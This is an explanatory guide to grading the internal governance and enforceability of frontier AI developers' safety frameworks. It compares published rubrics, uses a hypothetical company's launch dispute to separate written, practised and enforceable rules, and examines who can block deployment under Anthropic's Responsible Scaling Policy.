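# Grading the Internal Governance and Enforceability of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

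## What governance and enforceability criteria ask

A safety framework is a policy that a developer of advanced AI publishes to explain how it identifies, assesses, mitigates and governs catastrophic risks from its most capable systems. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Catastrophic risks include biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold for "catastrophic" at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, and acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary. There is no common standard for how much of this risk is acceptable, so each developer sets its own limit.

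Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. The company describes how its models could cause a catastrophe, tests each model for the capabilities that would make this possible, and names the safeguards it will add once a model crosses a given threshold. If the safeguards are not good enough, it promises to stop. The document also covers governance, meaning who runs this process, who checks it, and what happens when someone ignores it. Governance criteria grade that part of the document, and enforceability criteria grade whether anyone can hold the company to its promises.

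Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish their own frameworks. Four more signed later. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that helped popularise the idea. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing similar, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, while IBM and Samsung had published different kinds of documents.

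One of the voluntary Seoul commitments deals with accountability. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agree to keep their other promises by reviewing their internal governance and "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". A company could meet this low standard without giving anyone the power to stop a launch, and the clause does not specify what should happen after a breach.

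Outsiders grade frameworks partly because companies write them about themselves. A developer picks its own risk limit and its own tests, and few readers have the technical knowledge to judge how demanding they are. Alaga and colleagues worry about "safety washing", in which a company makes its policy sound better than it is. They also expect grades to expose gaps that companies can fix, to make companies compete for good marks, and to give regulators early practice at work they may soon have to do. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, add that once one company has made a promise, its rivals find it harder to call the promise impractical. This argument applies most strongly to governance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calculated that a company that copied its peers' best governance provisions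 would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%, the widest gap for any part of the frameworks.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act submit theirs to the EU's AI Office. California is still working out how to apply its law, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to matter well beyond the state.

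### Four questions

A grader may want to know whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. A grader may also want to know whether the company will follow it. Alaga and colleagues call these effectiveness and adherence, and a framework can do well on one and badly on the other. Governance and enforceability criteria are about adherence, and four questions cover most of the ground:

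1. Who decides whether to train or deploy a model?
2. Who can block that decision when the executives in charge want to go ahead?
3. How do people report breaches of the framework, and what happens to those responsible?
4. Do the commitments hold when competitors move ahead without them?

Companies differ widely in how precisely they specify who decides. Cohere's chief executive delegates to the company's Chief Scientist the final say on whether a product is ready. Meta assigns approval to "a leadership team" without naming its members. METR quotes both passages, but a grader could use only Cohere's to identify who approved a launch that went badly.

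Identifying who can block a decision takes more care, because a decision right can be the recognised power to approve, refuse, reverse or merely advise. Blocking power is the narrower power to stop a training run or deployment without the consent of the executives who want it. NVIDIA writes that separate risk teams have the authority to intervene in product launch decisions, which could mean that they can stop a launch or only that they can advise on it.

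Noncompliance is any failure by the company or its staff to do what the framework requires. OpenAI promises to investigate reports of noncompliance and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it finds them substantiated. That phrase could cover either a quiet conversation or a dismissal, and it doesn't specify what would happen if the chief executive broke the rules.

Competition can undo a commitment without anyone breaking it. Some developers include a competitor clause, which lets them relax or reconsider a commitment because of what other developers do. Some assess marginal risk, the risk their system adds to what other systems have already created. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that if every developer takes the others as its baseline, the standard can fall for all of them.

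A good answer to one of these questions means little without good answers to the others. Naming a decision-maker does not help much if nobody can block her decisions, and the power to block them is weak if overriding it has no consequences. A company with a clear decision-maker, a strong safety officer and a working complaints process can still rewrite its commitments as soon as a competitor releases a better model.

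### Written, practised and enforceable rules

Graders can also mistake a written rule for evidence of a company's conduct, or good conduct for evidence that the company is constrained. They need to distinguish between rules the company has written into its framework, rules its people follow, and rules someone outside can enforce, because a rule can be one of these without being the others.

Suppose a developer called Tarn has this sentence in its framework: "We will not deploy a model above our biological threshold until the Head of Safety has approved its safeguards in writing." A new model crosses the threshold. The launch is due on Thursday, and a rival released a strong model on Monday. The Head of Safety tests the filter that should stop the model from helping with pathogens, finds that it fails in 6 of 200 attempts, and withholds her signature. The chief executive still releases the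 model on Thursday, but only to existing customers, and calls the release an extended preview. Engineers repair the filter, and eleven days later the Head of Safety signs.

Document-only grading, which scores the published text without evidence of internal practice, will give Tarn a high mark because the sentence names an officer and makes her written approval a condition of launch. The mark is right for the text but wrong as a description of what happened on Thursday. Tarn's own files may not reveal the error, because they contain a signed approval and Tarn can say that a preview is not a deployment. A procedural compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its stated steps but not whether the resulting decisions were safe, would catch the problem only if the reviewer compared the dates and rejected Tarn's claim about the preview.

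Enforcement from outside the company is another question. A regulator would need a legal power to act on a breach of the company's own framework, and would have to find out about the eleven days and show that "deploy" covers a release to existing customers. A grader or customer who learned the whole story could embarrass Tarn, which is sometimes effective, but could not force it to withdraw the model.

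If the chief executive instead waits for the signature, the rule is both written and practised, and a grader has good reason to think better of Tarn. But the rule may still be unenforceable. If no outside body could have made her wait, she followed it by choice, and her successor may choose differently.

In another version of the example, Tarn has no such sentence, but its Head of Safety has twice stopped a launch and everybody at the company expects her to do so again. This practice may protect the public better than many written rules do, but document-only grading gives it no credit. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method may underrate a company that has strong habits but documents them poorly, and overrate one that doesn't follow through on its promises. They still defend grading the text, arguing that companies ought to publish these practices.

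In the last variation, a regulator has full legal powers and complete access to Tarn's records, but the sentence reads, "The Head of Safety will review safeguards as appropriate." The regulator can prove everything that happened on Thursday and still find no breach. A regulator enforcing a company's own rules can enforce only what is written, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Legislators could avoid this problem by putting the duty in the law itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for something of this kind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that his proposal would let regulators block releases they judged unacceptably risky, whatever the developer had written.

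Cases of a written rule failing in practice are easiest to find when the rule requires a public act. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results) although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. Outsiders could see that the card was missing, but they can't see most breaches of governance rules, such as a skipped meeting or an overruled officer.

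Companies can also change the written rule. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. Good frameworks do need revision, and a rewrite can make them stricter or looser, but the company then writes the rule, is bound by it and decides when it needs changing. Frequent revision also makes grading harder. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, so a governance grade is of little use without a version number and a date.

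### Vocabulary from older industries

Much of the language in governance rubrics comes from industries that have managed dangerous or expensive failures for decades. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for AI developers, drawing on banking, aviation and nuclear power. Methods for estimating how likely an accident is come from nuclear power and aviation, and the practice of protecting staff who report mistakes also comes from aviation. The roles of officers, committees and auditors come mostly from finance and the rules for publicly listed companies.

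A risk owner is the named person accountable for managing a particular risk. At Tarn, one executive might own the risk that customers use its models to make pathogens. The three lines model divides risk work between those who take and manage risks, those who advise and challenge them, and internal auditors who check both. The board of directors oversees all three groups. The EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility similarly but uses different names.

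| Part of the company | Its job | Typical holder | Closest term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Takes risks and manages them | Senior executives, risk owners, product and research teams | Systemic risk ownership |
| Second line | Advises and challenges the risk-takers | Chief risk officer and a central risk team | Systemic risk support and monitoring |
| Third line | Checks the risk-takers and their advisers | Internal audit | Systemic risk assurance |
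| Board | Oversees senior management | Risk committee or audit committee | Systemic risk oversight |

Internal audit staff are employees, but they report to the board's audit committee so that the executives they inspect do not control what the directors hear. US law has required listed companies to have an audit committee since 2002. Financial firms often add a risk committee, a small group of directors who concentrate on risk.

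These industries separate the people who take risks from the people who check them because an executive with a launch date to meet will tend to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. Campos and colleagues argue that without an independent challenger, senior managers favor deadlines and performance at the expense of safety. Managers at each level also have reasons to pass on good results and leave out bad ones, so the people at the top can underestimate a risk in good faith. Auditors guard against a slower problem, in which staff come to follow a procedure only for show because nobody checks it.

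Alaga and colleagues warn that separation can create red tape, which can slow safety staff down when they need to act fast. The analogy with older industries is also limited, because aviation does not rely on internal structure alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic failure conditions may occur (less than once in a billion flight hours), and the manufacturer has to meet that limit. An AI developer, even with three flawless lines of defense, is still checking itself against a limit it chose itself.

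Few frameworks describe such a structure. Of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, seven scored zero on internal audit and eight on having an executive risk officer. Six US companies have since promised something closer to it in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. They committed to internal controls, an internal team to oversee those controls, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee that hears from both the team and the assessor. The accord is voluntary, and Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judges that it adds little to what the companies had already promised.

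Safety officers can be hard to place in the three lines model. Campos and colleagues want the chief risk officer to stay out of risk decisions, since an officer who makes them would be checking her own work. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, the Responsible Scaling Officer both approved deployment decisions and oversaw how the company carried out the policy. They could not tell whether the role belonged with the people who take risks or the people who challenge them. Tarn's Head of Safety raises the same problem. The model is released on her signature, so she shares in the decision and somebody else ought to check it. A power only to refuse would fit the three lines model better, because an officer who could block a launch but not authorise one would never have to defend a launch she had approved.

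## Choosing a rubric and a scoring scale

A grader doesn't have to write a new rubric, because three published ones already cover governance. Alaga and colleagues proposed a general rubric in 2024 and illustrated it with five made-up frameworks. SaferAI wrote a much more detailed one, which Stelling and colleagues applied to twelve companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies and covers a good deal besides safety frameworks. None of these rubrics matches the four questions exactly, so a grader who adopts one will usually have to add to it.

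### What counts as governance

Alaga and colleagues handle governance mainly through two criteria. Compliance is how likely the company is to keep its commitments. It has four indicators:

- ownership, meaning whether it is clear who must implement the framework
- incentives, meaning whether those people gain from complying and lose from not complying, for instance through recognition or discipline
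- monitoring, meaning whether the company tracks compliance with drills, targets or protected channels for whistleblowers
- oversight, meaning whether particular people supervise the work, ideally people who don't also carry it out

Empowerment is whether the people who implement the framework are in a position to do so. It has two indicators, access to resources and autonomy. Resources include time, money, training, information and political capital. Autonomy is protection from colleagues with competing interests, such as the product team. At Tarn, the Head of Safety could own the sign-off and have a generous budget and an excellent team, but still lack autonomy because the head of product decides her bonus.

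SaferAI took its criteria from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, turning the framework's recommended practices into checklists that a scorer can compare with a company's text. The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Risk governance has 20 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
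| Decision-making | Risk owners; a management risk committee; rules for go/no-go decisions; escalation procedures |
| Advice and challenge | An executive risk officer; an advisory committee; a system for tracking risks; people who challenge management; risk reports to executives and the board; a central risk team |
| Audit | Internal audit; external audit |
| Board-level oversight | A board risk committee; a further oversight body outside the board |
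| Risk culture | Leaders' stated commitment; risk awareness among staff; freedom to speak up |
| Transparency | Publishing risks; publishing the governance structure; sharing information with peers and governments |

The criteria for decision-making, advice and challenge, and audit match the three lines model, with the board above them. Stelling and colleagues describe the whole set of criteria as aspirational. A low score means a company's document falls short of practice in older industries.

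The Future of Life Institute splits the subject between two of its six domains. Its Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions as indicators, which reduces all 20 governance criteria to a single indicator called risk governance. Its Governance & Accountability domain has four indicators. One covers the company's structure and mandate, particularly whether its legal set-up includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. The other three cover whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff have reason to feel safe using it. The grade for this domain therefore mostly reflects whistleblower protection rather than decision rights.

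### Letters, percentages and weights

Alaga and colleagues grade frameworks on each criterion using a six-letter scale from A to F. The grade depends on how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort is proportionate to the stakes. An A-class framework satisfies the criterion fully and leaves room for only marginal improvements. A C-class framework gets the core right but has notable gaps, and the company's effort is slightly too small for the stakes. An F-class framework needs work in almost every part.

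Because the stakes are part of the definition, a grade can fall while the text stays the same. A sign-off procedure that deserved a B when Tarn's models could barely write a lab protocol may deserve a D once they can troubleshoot one. That seems right to me for a judgment of adequacy, but it makes letter grades a poor way to track whether a company's wording has improved.

The letters go to the seven criteria. Grading all 21 indicators would often take too long, and Alaga and colleagues think that one overall grade would hide too much. They set no weights, though they acknowledge that the criteria probably differ in importance. If someone insists on a single number, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance (whether outsiders can verify the framework) instead of adding them:

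(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying the category scores stops a company from making up for a total failure in one category with excellence in another. If an A counts as 5 and an F as 0, a framework with an F for effectiveness and an A for the other two categories averages 3.3, better than a C, but its product is zero. However, the weights in the formula can't change the ranking, because they multiply every company's result by the same constant. A grader who wants adherence to matter more would have to raise its score to a power.

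SaferAI scores each criterion at one of seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to distinguish a passing mention from no mention. A score of 10% means the company barely acknowledges the point, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% means substantial detail with minor gaps. Like all document-only grades, these percentages describe only the text.

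Discretionary wording lowers the score. If Tarn changed "we will not deploy" to "we may delay deployment", it would lose marks even if the same Head of Safety did the same tests. xAI used "would" for its commitments in February 2025 and "may" throughout the August 2025 version, so Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores for outside testing, audit, escalation and information sharing. For some criteria, a company can recover the marks by promising an outside audit, because an auditor can check what the company does. I think the penalty is sound for anyone who wants to hold a company to its word, since it is hard for a company to break a vague promise.

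SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, and weights the criteria within each dimension by how important the team judges them to be. In risk identification, for example, known risks count for 40%, the search for unknown risks for 20%, and risk modelling for 40%. OpenAI scored 63%, 0% and 18% on these, so its score for risk identification is 0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18, or 32%. Readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the score using their own.

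The Future of Life Institute uses American school grades, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). It sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer can treat the lack of an independent audit as decisive while another cares most about whistleblowers. The institute then averages their grades for the domain. The grading sheets define absolute standards, so a company can't earn an A merely by beating its rivals. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a published C could mean that every reviewer chose C or that half chose B and half chose D. Alaga and colleagues sensibly suggest reporting the spread along with the average.

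### Who does the grading

How much weight a letter or percentage grade deserves depends on who awarded it and what information they had. Alaga and colleagues describe three grading methods. One is a survey, in which independent experts grade each criterion and give their reasons. More than 20 participants would be preferable, but few people have the expertise and the form takes a long time to fill in. Surveys are the cheapest of the three methods but leave little room for discussion.

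A Delphi study begins with the same survey. The organisers then send everyone the combined grades and anonymous summaries of the reasons for them, hold a workshop, and let participants change their grades. This exposes graders to arguments they hadn't considered, but it takes a lot of coordination, and participants may defer to the most eminent person in the room instead of following the best argument.

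In an audit, outsiders apply the rubric with access to confidential material. They can interview staff, read financial documents and watch safety tests. Alaga and colleagues consider audits particularly useful for assessing compliance and empowerment. For example, an auditor can ask Tarn's Head of Safety who decides her bonus, which won't be in the framework. Audits cost more, and they depend on the company cooperating and not interfering.

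Instead of using any of these methods, Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score the governance criteria for all twelve companies and two others check the scores for consistency and sound reasoning. They assessed only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers, partly so that companies that publish a lot would not have an advantage. Every score comes with quotations, an explanation and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can look up the passage behind it.

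The Future of Life Institute comes closest to the survey method, with a panel of seven AI researchers and governance specialists. It assigned reviewers to the domains they knew best, so not all seven graded every domain. It sent them evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, press investigations and answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied to the questionnaire, and the other four companies did not. For the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute also used evidence that SaferAI had collected, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. A grader should therefore not count agreement between the index and SaferAI about a company's framework as two independent findings.

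### Adoption or invention

The twelve companies' governance scores ranged from 7% (Cohere) to 49% (Anthropic), with a median of 20%. A company could score 75% by copying its peers' best provisions. Stelling and colleagues call this figure the peer ceiling, and they calculated it by combining the best score on each criterion using their usual weights. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling was only 28% and the median 17%.

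Stelling and colleagues suggest, with some caution, that good governance provisions exist but most companies haven't adopted them, while risk analysis still needs innovation because nobody yet knows how to write good risk tolerances for frontier AI. If they are right, graders can be stricter about governance, because companies have less excuse for a low mark.

The size of the governance gap is weaker evidence for the adoption reading than it looks. Suppose that on each criterion every company has a one-in-five chance of writing a strong provision, worth 75%, and otherwise scores 10%. The average company then scores 23%. The chance that at least one company in twelve has a strong provision is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, which puts the peer ceiling at about 70%. A large gap therefore appears whenever good provisions are scattered across companies, even if no company is good at governance overall. But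 the same arithmetic applies to risk analysis, where taking the best of twelve raised the score to only 28%. The contrast between the two dimensions is therefore real and favours the adoption reading.

Microsoft's score of 24% and Amazon's 22% are harder to explain. Both companies have run large corporate governance departments for decades, so they should be well ahead if the problem were only a failure to copy familiar practices. Stelling and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need its own governance practices, that these companies may not have bothered to write their existing practices into their frameworks, or that they may face different incentives to be specific. The second explanation fits Microsoft best, since its framework refers readers to the company's general governance procedures, including internal audit. If the first is correct, however, some of the necessary practices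 still have to be developed.

Across all 65 criteria, 24 of the top scores that make up the ceiling came from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company whose models are far from a dangerous threshold can promise a lot without having to act on it soon. One of these companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, has the best score on several governance criteria, and SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. I'd still discount the ceiling a little, because the people who defined a good provision also advised a company that scored well.

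For written provisions, then, the adoption reading mostly holds, though adoption can still be hard. No company scored above 50% on internal audit, on a central risk team, or on having people who challenge management. Banks have long had all three, so nobody needs to invent them, but each one takes some control away from executives. Chief executives can quickly copy a rival's reporting template and lose nothing. They will be more reluctant to copy a rule that lets a subordinate stop a launch.

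These scores are also getting old. Anthropic's 49% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and the Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. A grader should use the paper for its method and take current scores from the updated ratings. Small differences between scores should get little weight, because Stelling and colleagues give G42 38% for governance in their results and 42% in their discussion, and several other companies' scores also differ between the two sections.

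The institute's July 2026 grades are more recent. It publishes the index twice a year, so anyone quoting the grades should first check for a newer edition.

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Governance & Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
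| Mistral | F | F |

Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) received a D- for Safety Frameworks without having published one. The reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing safety commitments. This is a defensible way to judge a company, but it means that the grade does not always reflect a published framework. The grade also combines risk governance with three other indicators, so a company with excellent threat modelling and no independent oversight could get the same grade as one with the opposite profile.

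### Questions without an indicator

The table below matches each rubric to the four questions. "None" means the rubric has no indicator specifically for that question, though graders might raise it under another heading.

| Question | Alaga and colleagues | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Ownership | Risk owners; management risk committee; go/no-go rules | Part of risk governance |
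| Who can block? | None; autonomy and oversight come closest | None; risk officer, challenge and board committee come closest | None; risk governance and company structure come closest |
| How do people report breaches, and what happens to those responsible? | Monitoring; incentives | Freedom to speak up; internal and external audit; none for penalties | Three whistleblowing indicators; none for penalties |
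| Do commitments survive competition? | None | None in governance; counts under risk analysis | None; reviewers raise it in comments |

All three rubrics cover who makes decisions, although the Future of Life Institute's includes this in a broader indicator. The rubrics also cover reporting of breaches well, but they cover punishment much less. Only Alaga and colleagues mention discipline and financial consequences for people who don't comply, in an indicator that also covers rewards.

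None of the rubrics has an indicator for blocking power. Autonomy is close, but it covers only freedom from interference in one's job, which an adviser can have and still be overruled. SaferAI's criteria have a similar weakness. An advisory safety committee can score very well even if executives are free to decide without it, and a board can earn partial credit for oversight by receiving reports.

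Averaging makes this worse. Suppose Tarn's framework gives the Head of Safety a real veto but contains almost nothing else about governance. A scorer might give it 75% for its go/no-go rules, 50% for having an executive risk officer, and zero on the other 18 criteria. With equal weights, Tarn's governance score is 125 ÷ 20, or about 6%, lower than any of the twelve companies' scores. A rival with no veto that scores 50% on half the criteria gets 25%, which is above the median. SaferAI's weights could change these figures, but a rubric that adds up 20 practices will tend to give higher scores to companies that cover many of them, even though Tarn's veto might be worth more to the public than all the rest.

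The Future of Life Institute's index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also notes that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. A grader needs these findings, but they aren't visible in the published grades of C+ for OpenAI and C for Google DeepMind.

Competitor clauses are even easier to miss. Stelling and colleagues lower a company's score for measuring its risk against its rivals', but under risk analysis rather than governance. A company can therefore add a competitor clause without losing governance marks. Anthropic had the best governance score even though its policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Alaga and colleagues don't address competitor clauses. Their indicator for regular revision, under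 robustness, could lead a careless grader to reward a company for weakening its commitments.

The simplest remedy is to add two indicators to whichever rubric the grader chooses:

1. Which named person or body can stop a training run or deployment that the chief executive wants, and who can overrule them?
2. Does any provision let the company relax a commitment because of what another developer does?

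I would answer each question with yes, no or unclear, quote the passage that supports the answer, and print the answer beside the main score without averaging it in. Three options are crude, but in describing a committee, whether it can stop a launch matters more than whether it scores 50% or 75%.

### A rubric for a regulator, a researcher or a journalist

A regulator who can demand records should start with Alaga and colleagues' audit method, because grades for compliance and empowerment depend on facts that companies seldom publish but a regulator may be able to get. The letter grades are too imprecise to defend against a company's lawyers, since two competent graders could easily disagree about whether a framework deserves a C or a D. SaferAI's checklists would help because they specify which documents or practices an auditor should ask for. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria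 resemble some provisions of the EU's Code of Practice, but a high score does not prove legal compliance.

SaferAI's rubric is the best of the three for researchers. They can compare companies on the same criterion, check the quotation behind a score, and adjust the weights to see whether the ranking changes. SaferAI also intends to keep its method fixed, so researchers can score two versions of a framework and see which commitments became weaker. Their results would describe what companies have written, which may differ from what the companies do.

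A journalist will probably get the most out of the Future of Life Institute's index. Readers understand a D+ at once, and the index covers companies that have no framework, as well as conduct that would never appear in one, such as retaliation against staff who complained. The grade for the relevant domain is better to quote than the overall grade, which also reflects things like watermarking and military contracts. For a story about who could have stopped a launch, the reviewers' comments will be more useful than any of the letter grades.

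## Finding out who decides and whether a safety officer can refuse

A framework can mention a chief executive, a safety officer, two committees and a board without making clear which of them could stop a launch. Starting from each decision and working out who makes it is more useful than starting from job titles.

### Listing the decisions and the verbs

The grader notes the framework's version and date, then reads it through and lists every decision the company will have to make under it. A complete list usually includes:

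- whether a model has crossed a capability threshold
- whether its safeguards are good enough
- whether to start or continue training
- whether staff may use the model inside the company
- whether to release it
- whether to restrict or withdraw a model that is already in use
- what an ambiguous rule means
- whether to change the framework itself

For each decision, the grader records the person or body responsible and the exact verb the company uses. The verb matters because it indicates what would happen if they objected.

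| Verb | What an objection does | Decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Is informed | Nothing, since the decision may already be final | None |
| Reviews | Goes on file, where the decision-maker can ignore it | Advisory |
| Recommends | Reaches the decision-maker, who can reject it | Advisory |
| Approves | Stops the launch, if approval is a condition of launching | Possibly blocking |
| Determines | Settles the matter | Final |

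"Approves" causes the most trouble because it can describe a task without giving the power to refuse. Suppose Tarn's framework reads, "The Head of Safety approves safeguards for models above the biological threshold." The chief executive could launch a model before she had approved its safeguards, and nobody would have broken a rule. "We will not deploy until the Head of Safety has approved the safeguards" makes her approval a condition of deployment, so she can block a launch by refusing. Phrases such as "oversees" and "is responsible for" are weaker still, and a grader should treat them as advisory unless another sentence adds a power.

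Many decisions have no named decider. Companies write that "we" will determine whether a threshold has been crossed, or that a model will be released "once safeguards are judged adequate". The grader should keep the row for such a decision and write "nobody named", because the lack of a named decider is a finding. The grader should also check whether the framework joins two deciders with "or" or "and". If the chief executive *or* the safety officer can order a pause, either can do it alone. If the wording is *and*, both must agree, so either can prevent the pause.

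The finished table shows who takes part. To find out who would win an argument, the grader needs to ask some further questions:

- What happens if the people named disagree?
- Who appoints the safety officer, and who can remove her?
- What happens if nobody decides?
- On what grounds may she refuse?

It is easy to forget to ask who appoints the safety officer. If Tarn's chief executive can replace the Head of Safety the day before she would refuse a launch, her power to refuse means little. The default when nobody answers also matters, because people go on holiday, committees fail to meet, and busy executives can leave awkward memos unread. Silence counts as consent if Tarn's launch goes ahead after ten days without an answer, and as refusal if the launch waits. A model that is already public nearly always stays public when nobody answers.

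A Head of Safety can refuse more easily when the framework sets a measurable limit, because she can point to a failed test. If the standard is that risks must be "acceptable", she has to persuade her boss that he has misjudged them.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is good to practise on because it assigns more decisions to named people than most frameworks do. The table uses version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. The table abbreviates Responsible Scaling Officer as RSO.

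| Decision | Who | Verb | If they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Risk Report contains | Internal experts | Assess, draft | The CEO and RSO receive internal feedback but need not follow it |
| Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and what to develop or deploy as a result | CEO and RSO | Make the "ultimate determination" | No rule for disagreement |
| "Relevant" development and deployment decisions | RSO | Approves | No express rule that the launch must wait |
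| Whether major contracts fit the policy | RSO | Reviews | Advisory |
| What the policy means in a disputed case | RSO | Makes judgment calls | The RSO's reading stands, with no appeal described |
| Whether the public report leaves out too much to be judged fairly | RSO, CEO, board or trust | Any one can judge that it does | One is enough |
| Changes to the policy | CEO and RSO, then the board | Propose, then approve | The board can refuse; no rule if the CEO and RSO disagree |

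Anthropic gives the final decision to both the RSO and the CEO, and it doesn't say whose view prevails if they disagree.

On one reading, the RSO has a veto. The Risk Report goes to both officers for "final review and approval", which would normally mean that both must approve. The policy also gives the RSO a separate duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions, and doesn't name the CEO there. It would be odd to require the RSO's approval if the RSO couldn't withhold it. The RSO is also responsible for interpreting the policy, so an RSO who believed it granted a veto could say so with some authority.

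On another reading, the CEO and RSO are meant to decide together, and in a real dispute the more senior of the two gets his way. The policy doesn't explicitly make the RSO's approval a condition of launch. It lists approving decisions among the RSO's duties, along with reviewing contracts and making sure the work has enough resources. Anthropic calls the RSO a "designated member of staff" but doesn't specify who designates the RSO or who can reverse that choice. If the CEO can appoint a new RSO, he can choose one who interprets the policy differently.

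The wording favours the first reading, but not strongly enough to conclude that a named person can stop a deployment the chief executive wants. The right answer is "unclear", with both passages quoted beside it. Anthropic could make the answer yes by adding one sentence: "No model may be deployed without the RSO's written approval, and only the board may overrule or remove the RSO."

The redaction rule shows that Anthropic can write a rule that lets one person act alone. When a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must complete an outside review if any one of the RSO, the CEO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that the public version leaves out too much. The RSO can therefore trigger a review without the CEO's agreement. The policy doesn't assign power as clearly for the much bigger decision of whether to release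 the model.

Changes to the policy start as a proposal by the CEO and RSO, so an RSO who refused to propose a weaker rule might also keep it from reaching the board. Here too, though, Anthropic doesn't say whether one of them can propose a change without the other.

Another gap arises because Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports, and it states that a new report will not accompany every release. A model could come out two months after the last joint determination. The RSO's duty to approve "relevant" decisions may cover that release, but the policy doesn't define the term. For a publicly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, Anthropic promises to publish a separate risk analysis, but it doesn't name anyone who must approve it. Its Risk Reports also discuss whether decisions to start using some models internally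 since the previous report still seem reasonable. These reviews help document past decisions but can't block them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment, which a grader can use alongside the policy to fill that row.

Some rows list only "we" as the decision-maker. No specific person or body is assigned to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, or whether a comparison with competitors' models plays a "major role" in the case for going ahead. If the comparison does play a major role, the CEO and RSO can no longer approve the report alone and need the board and the trust. Presumably the CEO and RSO judge this themselves, which would let them decide whether to give up their own authority. There is also no separate procedure for withdrawing a model that is already public, though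 the joint power over "deployment plans" may extend to it.

An RSO's grounds for refusing have become less definite over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. An RSO could have pointed to a missing safeguard. Since version 3.0, the company has instead asked whether it can make a strong argument for safety and whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Anthropic concedes that people may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment. An RSO who wants to stop a launch now has to persuade the CEO on these questions, so the lack of a rule for resolving their disagreements matters more than it did in 2023.

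A grader should also find out who holds the job. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its Chief Science Officer, would take over as RSO from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and then the Chief Technology Officer. Someone of that standing is far harder to sideline than a newly hired compliance manager. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain company matters. But a founder who also helps run the research has a large financial stake in the company and a second job that depends on new models. Such a person may be independent of the CEO but still have a personal interest in launching a model.

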